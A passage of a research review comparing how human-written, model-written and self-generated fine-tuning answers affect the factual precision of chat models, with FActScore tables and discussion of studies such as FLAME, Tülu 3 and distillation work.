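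The Pythia-based models Oasst-pythia and Dolly have nearly twice as many parameters as Alpaca 7B, yet they scored 15 and 18 points lower. Size therefore does not explain their low scores, and the difference in pretraining is a more likely cause.

Meta and EleutherAI had different aims. Touvron and colleagues wanted the best possible performance from models that are cheap to run, so they trained small models on far more text than was usual. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia as a set of models for studying how training works, so they gave every size the same data in the same order and kept the design consistent, even where they expected this to hurt the smaller models. They describe top performance as "not necessarily a core requirement".

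Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The table compares the Pile with Meta's training mixture for LLaMA, using the proportions in *The Pile* (2021) and the LLaMA paper. The token counts by source and the numbers of passes are estimates based on those proportions.

| | LLaMA 13B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 82%, about 820 billion tokens | 18%, about 54 billion tokens |
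| Wikipedia | 4.5%, in 20 languages | 1.5%, English only |
| Passes over the Wikipedia text | About 1.75 | About 2.7 |
| Biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed | No separate source | 17% |

LLaMA's lead probably didn't come from seeing Wikipedia articles more often, even though the test checks biographies against Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up a larger share of LLaMA's training data than of Pythia's, but LLaMA's share covers twenty languages, and Pythia's training went through the English Wikipedia more times than LLaMA 13B's went through its Wikipedia text.

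LLaMA's web text seems a better explanation. Meta used about fifteen times as much text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered most of it in a way that may have helped with biographies. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages that did not look like references. The remaining pages plausibly repeated many of the facts in Wikipedia biographies.

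How often a fact appears in the training text affects how well a model recalls it. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task correlated with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. The correlation appeared about 45% of the way through training and was largely absent from smaller models. A larger and more varied training set contains more mentions of each person, which should help most with people who are not famous.

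Min and colleagues list only the base model, the data and the training recipe as possible reasons for the gaps among open-weight models of similar size. They do not attribute the gaps to human-written answers. Nobody established the cause by retraining Pythia on Meta's data.

### Low scores with model-written answers

MPT Chat and StableLM-tuned learned mostly from model-written answers and still scored poorly. MPT Chat reached 30.1, about nine points below Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, although its training data included both Alpaca's and ShareGPT conversations. Its base model seemed as strong as LLaMA 7B, since Databricks reports that each had the top score on six of twelve academic tests.

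Either those tests are a poor guide to how much a base model knows about people, or something else in MPT Chat's training lowered its precision. Its developers had also trained it on three other datasets, and checking whether one of them was responsible would require retraining the model without it. The comparison shows that training on ChatGPT's answers and starting from a base model with good benchmark results were not enough to match Vicuna.

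StableLM-tuned had the lowest score, 17.3. Dolly's human-written examples are an unlikely cause, since they make up at most about 3% of the model's fine-tuning data, judging by the dataset sizes in Stability AI's official model description, *stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b*. The model declined a third of the requests, more than any other, yet was the least accurate on those it answered.

Its base model was probably weak. Stability AI later replaced it with a version that *StableLM-Base-Alpha-7B-v2* describes as "addressing previous shortcomings" with better data sources and proportions. The first version was trained on 800 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Pythia, so a high token count alone did not produce accurate biographies.

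According to Stability AI's *stablelm-base-alpha-7b*, the first version's training data "builds on The Pile". The three lowest-scoring models therefore all come from base models that were trained on the Pile or an extension of it, while their fine-tuning answers came from different authors. This pattern suggests that the base models explain the low scores, but it doesn't establish this, because there are only three models and they also differ in other ways.

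### Similar precision, different biographies

Multiplying a model's FActScore by the number of facts in its typical biography gives a rough count of the supported facts, and the rest are unsupported.

| Chat model | FActScore | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 8 | 9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7 | 7 | 10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 18 | 28 |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | 25.1 | 10 | 30 |
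| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 5 | 19 |

Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B differ by less than one point in precision, but Vicuna's biography contains about eleven more correct facts and about eighteen more unsupported ones. Which model is better depends on whether the reader intends to check the facts.

Vicuna's score may also understate its factual knowledge. If its precision also falls towards the end of a biography, its first 17 facts are more accurate on average than the whole biography. It would be fairer to score only the opening facts of each biography or to ask both models for biographies of the same length.

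Oasst-pythia gave slightly more supported facts than Alpaca 13B but more than three times as many unsupported ones, so its precision was about half as high. Ranking the models by number of supported facts puts Oasst-pythia, which was trained on human-written answers, ahead of Alpaca 13B, which was trained on model-written answers. Ranking them by precision reverses the order. Neither ranking isolates the effect of the training answers, because the base models also differ.

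The answers in the training data seem to have affected the length of the models' answers more clearly than their precision. In Wang and colleagues' figures, Dolly's answers are on average 1.4 times as long as Alpaca's, OASST1's are 3.3 times as long and ShareGPT's are 5.5 times as long. The chat models trained on these datasets follow the same order in the number of facts they gave per biography, with about 17 for the Alpaca models, 25 for Dolly, 40 for Oasst-pythia and 46 to 51 for the Vicuna models. Dolly and Oasst-pythia share a base model, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between those two.

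How often a model refuses also seems to depend on the answers it was trained on. ChatGPT declined 16% of the requests, and the Vicuna models, MPT Chat and StableLM-tuned, which were all trained on ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT, declined between 9% and 33%. InstructGPT almost never declined, and neither did the Alpaca models trained on its answers. Dolly and Oasst-pythia appear never to have declined either. However, the general-purpose detector in Min's released code counts a reply as a refusal only if it begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more". If the same rule produced the published figures, they may leave out refusals that were worded differently.

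## Human-written versus model-written training answers on the same base model

The 2023 biography scores can't be used to determine D, the number of points a chat model gains when its developer replaces human-written training answers with model-written ones. Researchers have run several experiments that change the training answers but keep the same base model. On tests of factual recall, the resulting models usually differ by a few points, and neither kind of answer consistently produces the higher score. But most of these experiments use exam questions or short answers, and the one that checks long answers fact by fact also changes the amount and subject matter of the training data.

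### Training on ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT dialogue from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers in the HC3 corpus, and 10,000 examples from two Discord servers. Crowd workers rated the fine-tuned models' answers highly, but the models scored below their base models on Natural Questions.

| Training answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
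| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT dialogue | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted question-and-answer pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The 13B model scored three points higher than the 7B model before fine-tuning and five points higher after either kind of fine-tuning.

The scoring rule may explain part of the loss and part of the gain. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, which is usually a name, a date or a short phrase. A model trained on chat may reply with a full sentence and lose the point even if the sentence contains the right name. For the targeted examples, the researchers asked ChatGPT for answers of "just a few words", a format that suits exact-match scoring. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

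The drop from 17 to 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model lost facts. MMLU is a better test of whether it gained any, because reply length matters less in a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy on MMLU did not rise either.

The experiment can't measure D because none of the models was trained on human-written answers. HC3 contains answers by both people and ChatGPT to the same questions, but the researchers used only ChatGPT's.

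### Why the raters missed the errors

Each of the 71 crowd workers saw a request and two anonymous answers, one of them ChatGPT's, and picked the better answer overall or declared a tie. Their task did not include checking facts. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 70% of outputs rated at least equal to ChatGPT's includes ties, so it is not the share of cases in which raters preferred the imitation.

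The fine-tuned model's answers were hard to tell from ChatGPT's by style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the LLaMA base model's answer also contained one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the fully fine-tuned model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's outputs authoritative in tone. That rose to 99% after only 20 million tokens of training, about the same as ChatGPT's 98%.

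One request was for an explanation of how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues call the imitation model's completely inaccurate. A rater would have had to know the subject or spend time looking it up to notice the errors. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and harder requests.

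### Human-written and model-written datasets on LLaMA 13B

Wang and colleagues included human-written answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of their datasets, with the same learning rate and number of passes. One of the resulting models was trained on Dolly's examples, the combination missing from the biography comparison.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | MMLU, no worked examples | MMLU, five worked examples | TyDiQA, no passage | TruthfulQA |
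|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 46.4 | 11.5 | 26.2 |
| Dolly | People | 45.6 | 45.1 | 11.6 | 32.9 |
| Open Assistant | People | 43.3 | 36.7 | 10.3 | 48.6 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 7.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 6.2 | 56.7 |
| ShareGPT | Chat models, mainly ChatGPT | 49.3 | 47.7 | 7.1 | 60.0 |

Wang and colleagues tested factual knowledge with MMLU. Training on ShareGPT raised the base model's score by 7.0 points without worked examples in the prompt, but by only 1.3 points with five, so most of the larger gain probably reflects a better grasp of the exam format. The smaller gain is close to the result of Gudibande and colleagues, who also used five worked examples and saw no gain from similar data. With worked examples, the models trained on Dolly, Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT score within three points of one another,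 while the one trained on Open Assistant scores almost ten points below the base model.

TyDiQA consists of short questions in eleven languages. In the version shown here, the model has to answer from memory and is scored on how much its words overlap with a reference answer. Models trained on either human-written dataset scored higher than those trained on any of the three model-written ones. Length can't explain this order, because long replies lower the overlap and Open Assistant's training answers are more than three times as long as Alpaca's. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data with little multilingual text makes a model lose some of its ability in other languages. That could explain Open Assistant's advantage, since its volunteers wrote in many languages, but not the result for Dolly, whose examples are in English. The pattern only partly holds on LLaMA 7B, where Dolly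 still leads with 9.7 but Open Assistant drops to 6.8, slightly below Alpaca and ShareGPT.

TruthfulQA has 818 questions that invite a common misconception. Two trained classifiers judge whether each reply is true and whether it is informative, and the table gives the share of replies that are both. Scores differ by up to 27 points between datasets, but neither human-written nor model-written answers consistently lead to higher scores. Open Assistant (human-written) scores higher than Alpaca (model-written), which scores higher than Dolly (human-written).

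Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the most informative pair because they contain the same 52,000 requests and differ only in which model wrote the answers, text-davinci-003 for Alpaca and GPT-4 for GPT4-Alpaca. With GPT-4's answers, the share of true replies on TruthfulQA rose from 39.9% to 69.0%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99.9% to 87.5%. MMLU scores rose by 1.9 points without worked examples and 0.2 with them, and the TyDiQA score fell by 1.7. Training on GPT-4's answers thus made the model much better at avoiding popular falsehoods, partly because it gave fewer informative replies, but hardly changed how much it could recall.

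None of these tests checks a long answer fact by fact. Wang and colleagues collected long answers, but GPT-4 judged only which of two it preferred. Its preferences correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's replies, so they are weak evidence of accuracy.

Human raters came closer to checking facts, because the eighteen researchers and students could use Google and accepted an answer only if it had no significant errors. They accepted more answers from a 65B model trained only on human-written data than from a 7B model trained on a mixture of human-written and model-written data, whereas GPT-4 had ranked the 7B model higher. But the raters gave one verdict per answer, which doesn't show how many false statements it contained, and the two models differed in size as well as training data.

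### Checking long answers fact by fact

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide the missing measurement in *Stick to What You Know*, although they designed the study to test whether a model makes fewer false statements if its training answers contain only facts that the base model already knows. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on two unaltered datasets. One was OASST1, reduced to the opening exchange of each English conversation, which left 3,468 human-written answers. The other was the much larger Tülu 3 mixture from the Allen Institute for AI.

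They then asked each model to describe 500 names from WildHallucinations and to write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split the answers into claims, and the smaller GPT-4o mini checked the claims against Google results or, for the biographies, Wikipedia. They left out claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. Unlike the original, their version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported. The number of facts per answer in the table is calculated from the published totals.

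| | Tülu 3 | OASST1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations: FActScore | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| Supported facts per answer | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| False facts per answer | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Biographies: FActScore | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Supported facts per answer | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| False facts per answer | 10.3 | 18.1 |

At face value, D is 2.8 points on WildHallucinations and −0.8 on biographies. Neither model refused more than four requests in either test, so how refusals are counted makes little difference, though excluding them would halve the OASST1 model's lead on biographies to about 0.4 points.

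In the 2023 comparison, Oasst-pythia, which was also trained on the human-written answers in OASST1, trailed Alpaca 13B by 22.6 points. If those answers had caused most of the gap, the OASST1 model built on Qwen 3 would probably have fallen far behind too, but it did not. The weakness of the Pythia base model is therefore a more likely explanation, although the same answers could affect Pythia and Qwen differently.

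The small lead on WildHallucinations is hard to interpret, partly because Becker and colleagues report no significance test between these two models. The OASST1 model's answers were also longer, with about 29% more checkable facts per answer on WildHallucinations and 80% more in biographies. If precision falls towards the end of an answer, as Min and colleagues found, the Tülu 3 model's shorter answers give it an advantage. In biographies, the two models had the same precision, so the OASST1 model stated nearly twice as many correct facts and nearly twice as many false ones.

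The same study compared a second pair of models, both built on OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight base model from the Allen Institute. The institute's own supervised fine-tuned version, trained on the Dolci collection, scored 75.6 on WildHallucinations and 34.7 on biographies. The version that Becker and colleagues trained on a few thousand human-written answers from OASST1 scored 75.8 and 35.2. This comparison is looser because different teams trained the two models, but it again shows almost no difference in average precision on both tests.

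### How much of Tülu 3 models wrote

Tülu 3's fine-tuning data includes answers written by both people and models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists the sources of the 939,344 examples. The developers kept existing answers by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o. Where a request had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, they generated a new one with GPT-4o. Sorting the sources by whether people or models wrote the answers gives the following estimate.

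| Who wrote the answers | Examples | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, among them GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717,000 | 76% | WildChat, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak, CoCoNot, Evol CodeAlpaca, NuminaMath-TIR, OpenMathInstruct 2, and the developers' new maths, code and instruction tasks |
| Mostly people, or labels from older datasets | 205,000 | 22% | FLAN v2, Aya, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
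| People writing as a chat assistant | 17,000 | 2% | No Robots, OpenAssistant, 240 examples by the developers |

About three-quarters of the answers therefore come from models. The last row includes 7,132 OpenAssistant examples, twice as many as the whole OASST1 set that Becker and colleagues used. The two training sets probably share some answers, so the comparison is between a small human-written set and a much larger mixture that also contains similar material.

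Tülu 3 also has about 270 times as many examples, and half of them are maths or code, which teach a model little about people and places. A larger set could help by giving the model more practice, or hurt by weakening its recall of facts it had already learned. Becker and colleagues' scores combine the effects of all these differences with the effect of whether a human or a model wrote the answers.

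*Tulu 3* gives a more direct clue to what the model-written answers contribute. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the full training mixture and, separately, on versions with one part removed. They tested each model on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works of varying fame. The 8B model scored 29.3% with the full mixture, 28.9% without the 100,000 WildChat conversations, whose answers GPT-4 wrote, and 29.5% without the maths data. The 70B base model fine-tuned on the full mixture scored 48.6%.

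Other training mixtures do change PopQA scores. An 8B Llama 3 model trained on Tülu 2, an earlier mixture from the same developers, scored 23.3%. But *Tulu 3* notes that many of the lowest benchmark scores come from models that fail to follow the format of the worked examples, so such a gap does not necessarily mean that the model lost facts.

### Distillation from closed models

Tülu 3 is largely an example of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. When the teacher is closed, the student can usually learn only from its written answers. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. For facts, this extra information has a drawback, which is easiest to see in the size of the correction at each training step.

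Let p be the student's current probability for the correct token and q the teacher's. The upward push on the correct token's score is

1 − p, when the student trains on a text that contains the correct token

q − p, when it trains on the teacher's probabilities

Suppose a student model gives the right birth year a probability of 0.1. A training text with the right year pushes the student toward that answer with a strength of 0.9. A teacher model that is nearly certain of the year (q = 0.9) gives a push of 0.8, while one that is unsure (q = 0.2) gives a push of only 0.1, so the student barely learns the fact.

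*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found this pattern with OLMo-2 7B Instruct as the teacher. The researchers sorted factual examples into five groups by how widely the teacher spread its probability across tokens. In the group with the widest spread, the teacher gave the correct token the lowest probability, the student received the weakest corrections, and factual recall was worst. The problem was greater in mid-training, a stage between the bulk of pretraining and fine-tuning. By then the student had already learned most of the facts that the teacher predicted with high confidence, and the remaining facts were the ones for which the teacher's training signal was weakest.

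A student model trained on a closed model's output learns from a single written answer at full weight, even if the teacher guessed a fact in it, such as a birth year. The text may not show that the teacher was uncertain. Gudibande and colleagues raise a related concern, that training a model to imitate a more knowledgeable one can teach it to guess.

Recent studies of distillation and facts have mostly examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their main teacher is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, but the students are trained on text it generates, as they would be with a closed model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared such students with counterparts without this training. The students had lower average accuracy across two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, in every case, despite small gains on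 individual tests, such as a rise from 74.1% to 75.2% on TriviaQA for a 70B Llama model.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher error rates for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers on three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval. It traces most of the errors in 200 HaluEval cases to faulty reasoning steps, which points to the long chains of reasoning as a cause, rather than false facts in DeepSeek-R1's answers. HaluEval partly tests whether a model can judge statements it is given, which is a different skill from writing accurate ones.

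*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On questions that depend on recall, the students often wrote fluent but false answers, which the paper attributes to overconfidence learned from the teacher model. Because the researchers selected failures, the cases show how distillation can do harm but not how often it does.

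These results show that a strong teacher does not guarantee a more factual student. They don't show that model-written answers are worse than human-written ones, because none of the three studies trained a matching student on human-written reasoning, and chains of thought differ greatly from ordinary chat answers.

### The same requests with different authors

A cleaner design has different authors answer the same requests, then trains the same base model separately on each set of answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, answer about 454,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, then fine-tuned four base models on each set of answers.

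The score came from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates replies to 80 sets of questions from 1 to 10. Training on Llama's answers gave higher scores than training on Gemma's for all four base models, including Google's own Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.82 with Llama's answers and 6.40 with Gemma's. When Ma and colleagues instead used the original chatbot replies from 2023, some of them by closed GPT and Claude models, the same base model scored only about 4.1. Answers from newer open-weight models were more useful for training than older ones that came partly from closed models. But no person wrote any of the answers, and MT-Bench measures general quality, so a fluent but false reply might lose few points.

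In another experiment in the same study, Ma and colleagues translated the requests into Japanese, had the two models answer them, and trained several base models on the resulting pairs. The trained models became much better at following Japanese instructions. They did well in creative writing and science but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. They had learned how to respond in Japanese from some 450,000 model-written examples, but had not gained the local knowledge that their base models lacked.

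*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) compares training on human-written answers with training on answers to the same questions by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B consistently did better after training on the model-written answers. Before training, these answers also had lower perplexity for both models, meaning that the models gave them a higher probability. The researchers suggest that a language model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Both models had already been trained for chat, so earlier fine-tuning may have contributed to the lower perplexity.

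*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also found an advantage for model-written answers. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-4's answers led to much better results on tasks outside the training domain than the datasets' reference labels did. A reference label may give only the final result, while GPT-4 can also write out the steps, so part of the advantage may come from including those steps rather than from having a model write the answer.

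Both studies measure accuracy on set tasks. A familiar style could help a student model solve maths problems without making the birth years it gives in biographies more accurate. Low perplexity also doesn't show that the student model has learned the facts in an answer, because most tokens in a fluent sentence are easy to predict and only a few carry the name or date.

No published study appears to have trained the same base model separately on human-written and model-written answers to the same requests, then compared the factual precision of the resulting models' long answers. HC3 already contains suitable pairs of answers. The two sets would need to be similar in length, because length alone can change the score. The experiment would also need to record how many facts in each set the base model could already reproduce before training. Otherwise, a difference in precision might only reflect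 more obscure facts in one set.

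## Training a model on its own answers

Suppose an annotator writes a training biography of the cyclist Tomás Arrieta and includes a birth year that the base model never learned. Fine-tuning rewards the model for producing that year. The model may memorise it, but it may also learn to give a birth year for any cyclist, even when it hasn't learned the year. If the base model had written the biography, it might have left the year out.

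In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning by having the base model write the training answers to factual requests. They prompted it with five example requests and answers, followed by the new request, and it continued the pattern. The method's weakness is that training also reinforces the base model's own errors.

### The pilot on biographies

Lin and colleagues began with Llama-2 7B and a single task, writing biographies. They had the base model write ten biographies for each of 495 people from memory. To get a more accurate set, they had the same model write biographies with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies, without passages, on 183 other people.

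| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The model trained on the more accurate biographies made more errors. It gave as many correct facts as the other model and about two more wrong ones. Style is an unlikely explanation, because the same model wrote both sets of biographies, and they were of similar length with and without passages. The passages supplied facts that the model could not recall, and Lin and colleagues conclude that training on such facts encouraged it to state things it didn't know.

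The gap is only 2.2 points and comes from one training run of each kind. The model trained on biographies it wrote also scored slightly below its base model. The pilot therefore suggests that self-generated data does less harm than unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't show that self-generated data makes a model more factual.

### Human-written and self-generated answers at 70B

The main experiment used Llama-2 70B and 3,200 English requests from OASST1, each with its top-ranked human answer. Lin and colleagues used a fine-tuned model to identify 1,013 requests that needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia. To generate the model's own answers to a request, they prompted the base model with the five most similar requests in the dataset and their human answers, then sampled ten answers.

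One version of the model learned only from human-written answers, and another only from its own answers. A third, mixed version, which the researchers recommend, used the model's own answers for factual requests and human-written answers for the rest.

| Llama-2 70B | Biographies: FActScore | Correct / wrong facts | Alpaca Fact: FActScore | FAVA: FActScore | FAVA: correct / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
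| Base model with examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – | – | – |
| Human-written | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| Self-generated | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 18.3 / 24.2 |
| Mixed | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 19.3 / 22.4 |

On biographies, the model trained on its own answers scored 3.8 points higher than the one trained on human-written answers. It made 1.5 fewer correct claims per biography and 6.2 fewer incorrect ones, so incorrect claims made up about four-fifths of the difference.

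Unfamiliar facts in the training answers could have caused this, but so could the answers' length. OASST1's answers may have trained the model to keep writing after it ran out of facts it could state correctly. The base model wrote the shortest biographies and had the highest precision. Lin and colleagues did not match the lengths of the answers, so their scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

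Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that unfamiliar facts caused all of the loss in precision. For one version, they chose each training answer at random, with an equal chance of it being human-written or self-generated, regardless of the type of request. This version scored 48.4, almost the same as the version trained without any human-written answers. If human-written answers lower precision, using them half the time should have caused part of the loss.

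Alpaca Fact consists of 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions. Training on self-generated answers raised the score there by 3.4 points. On FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-intensive requests from several sources, the self-generated version scored 1.1 points lower than the human-written one. It made fewer wrong statements on FAVA too, but lost even more correct ones. Some of FAVA's requests come from Open Assistant, the source of the human-written training answers, so the test may have favoured the model trained on those answers.

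The self-generated version was also slightly worse at following instructions. On the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the self-generated version's answers to those of the human-written version 48.1% of the time. The mixed version won 51.2% of its comparisons, so keeping human-written answers for requests such as stories and advice made up for the loss.

### Wikipedia text against self-generated text

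*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* controls for length. The researchers used three existing chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B and Llama-2 7B Chat, and three kinds of request: biographies, plot summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. They trained each model either on Wikipedia text about a subject or on ten answers it had written about that subject.

They split every text into atomic facts, removed some of them, and had another model join the rest into a paragraph. For each subject, all versions kept the same number of facts. If no fact survived, the training answer became a refusal. They chose the facts in three ways:

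- **Random choice:** facts stay or go regardless of whether they are true. This comes closest to FLAME, which does not check the model's answers.
- **Document filter:** a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck keeps the facts that the subject's Wikipedia article supports.
- **Internal filter:** a simple classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations as it processes a fact and predicts whether the fact is true. The researchers trained the probe on MiniCheck's verdicts about other subjects.

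The table gives the percentage of supported facts in the models' answers about new subjects.

| Request and model | Before training | Wikipedia text | Self-generated, random choice | Self-generated, document filter | Self-generated, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies: Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies: Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
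| Plots: Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots: Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots: Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical: Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical: Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical: Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Training on self-generated text gave better results than training on Wikipedia text in all nine cases with either truth filter, but in only six without one. On medical terms, Mistral scored 15.7 points lower when trained on unfiltered self-generated text than on Wikipedia text, and Llama-2 scored 7.7 points lower. The medical requests asked for an expert-level paragraph with numerical details, which may have led the models to invent numbers and then learn from them. For Mistral's biographies, unfiltered self-generated text was also slightly worse than Wikipedia text.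 Adding the document filter raised the score by 16 points, and replacing it with the internal filter raised it by another seven.

All four trained versions of Mistral in the table declined between 27% and 30% of the biography requests, so refusals don't explain its gains there. On plots, however, the version trained on randomly chosen facts declined two-thirds of the requests. Its lead over the version trained on Wikipedia text is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate on the same titles.

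All the trained models gained precision but gave less detail. Mistral's biographies contained 63 facts before training and about ten afterwards. With the best training set, supported facts fell from roughly 19 per biography to eight, while unsupported ones fell from 44 to between two and three. Some answers became nearly empty, such as a biography stating that "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." The internal filter may contribute to this, since it kept shorter facts than the document filter did.

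Much of the improvement seems to come from how the models answer rather than from better recall of facts. Mistral's precision on biographies also rose, to 68.6%, after training on its own filtered plot summaries, from which it could learn nothing about the people in the test. But it then declined 44.5% of the biography requests.

After training on its own document-filtered answers, Llama-2 was right on 65.8% of the short TriviaQA questions it answered, compared with 39.8% after training on the dataset's reference answers. But the self-trained version declined 54% of the questions, while the other version declined none. If abstentions count as not correct, the self-trained version's accuracy falls to about 30%, below the other version's 39.8%. Mistral declined less often, and its self-trained version remained more accurate under the same rule, at about 59% compared with 44% for the version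 trained on reference answers.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit of filtered self-generated text. MiniCheck supplied the document filter and the probe's training labels and also graded the test answers, so the filters selected facts by nearly the same standard used to score the answers. Training also repeated each Wikipedia passage more often, because each subject had one passage but ten self-generated answers. The experiment is only indirect evidence about datasets such as OASST1, because it used encyclopedia articles rather than chat answers written by people.

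### Attempts to repeat FLAME's result

Becker and colleagues compared FLAME directly with human-written OASST1 answers on Qwen 3 4B. Amatya and colleagues used Llama-2 70B, the base model in the original experiment. Both teams rebuilt the mixed version, which uses self-generated answers only for factual requests.

| Experiment | Base model | Test | Human-written | Mixed version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
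| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | Biographies | 44.7 | 49.5 | +4.8 |
| | | Alpaca Fact | 38.6 | 41.4 | +2.8 |
| | | FAVA | 54.4 | 54.2 | −0.2 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | Biographies | 53.9 | 54.6 | +0.7 |
| | | Alpaca Fact | 44.3 | 45.5 | +1.2 |
| | | FAVA | 54.7 | 54.2 | −0.5 |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | WildHallucinations | 74.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| | | Biographies | 34.1 | 33.4 | −0.7 |

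Training Qwen 3 4B on its own answers did not improve its results on either test. FLAME looks slightly worse in the counts published by Becker and colleagues than in the averages. The FLAME model gave about as many supported facts per answer as the human-trained model, but about one more false fact on WildHallucinations and nearly two more in biographies.

On Llama-2 70B, Amatya and colleagues found differences in the same direction as in the original experiment on each test, but the gain on biographies shrank from 4.8 points to 0.7. They still consider FLAME's claim about factuality reproduced, because they judge the whole method, which also includes preference tuning. The mixed version was also worse at following instructions than the human-written version. GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to a common reference model's 19.3% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the human-written version.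 In the original experiment, the mixed version had done slightly better.

Amatya and colleagues also applied FLAME's supervised stage to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already a chat model. Precision under VeriScore fell from 35.1% to 33.4% on biographies and from 61.8% to 59.4% on Alpaca Fact. The test had no version trained on human-written answers for comparison, but the results give no sign that training a finished chat model on its own unfiltered answers improves it.

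### Why the results differ

A small model may have too little knowledge to benefit from training on its own answers. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the 7B base model's biographies had a precision of 39.1% and the 70B model's 53.1%, so a smaller model trains on more of its own errors. Qwen 3 4B may also have had less to gain from avoiding human-written answers, because in a test by Becker and colleagues it already recalled about four-fifths of the factual claims in OASST1's answers.

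Amatya and colleagues used the same model as Lin and colleagues, Llama-2 70B, so neither size nor the base model can explain why the gain nearly vanished in their reproduction. However, they left out of the self-generated training set the 1,630 examples that Lin and colleagues had included to teach the model to grade answers. Becker and colleagues departed further from the original, using a learning rate ten times as high.

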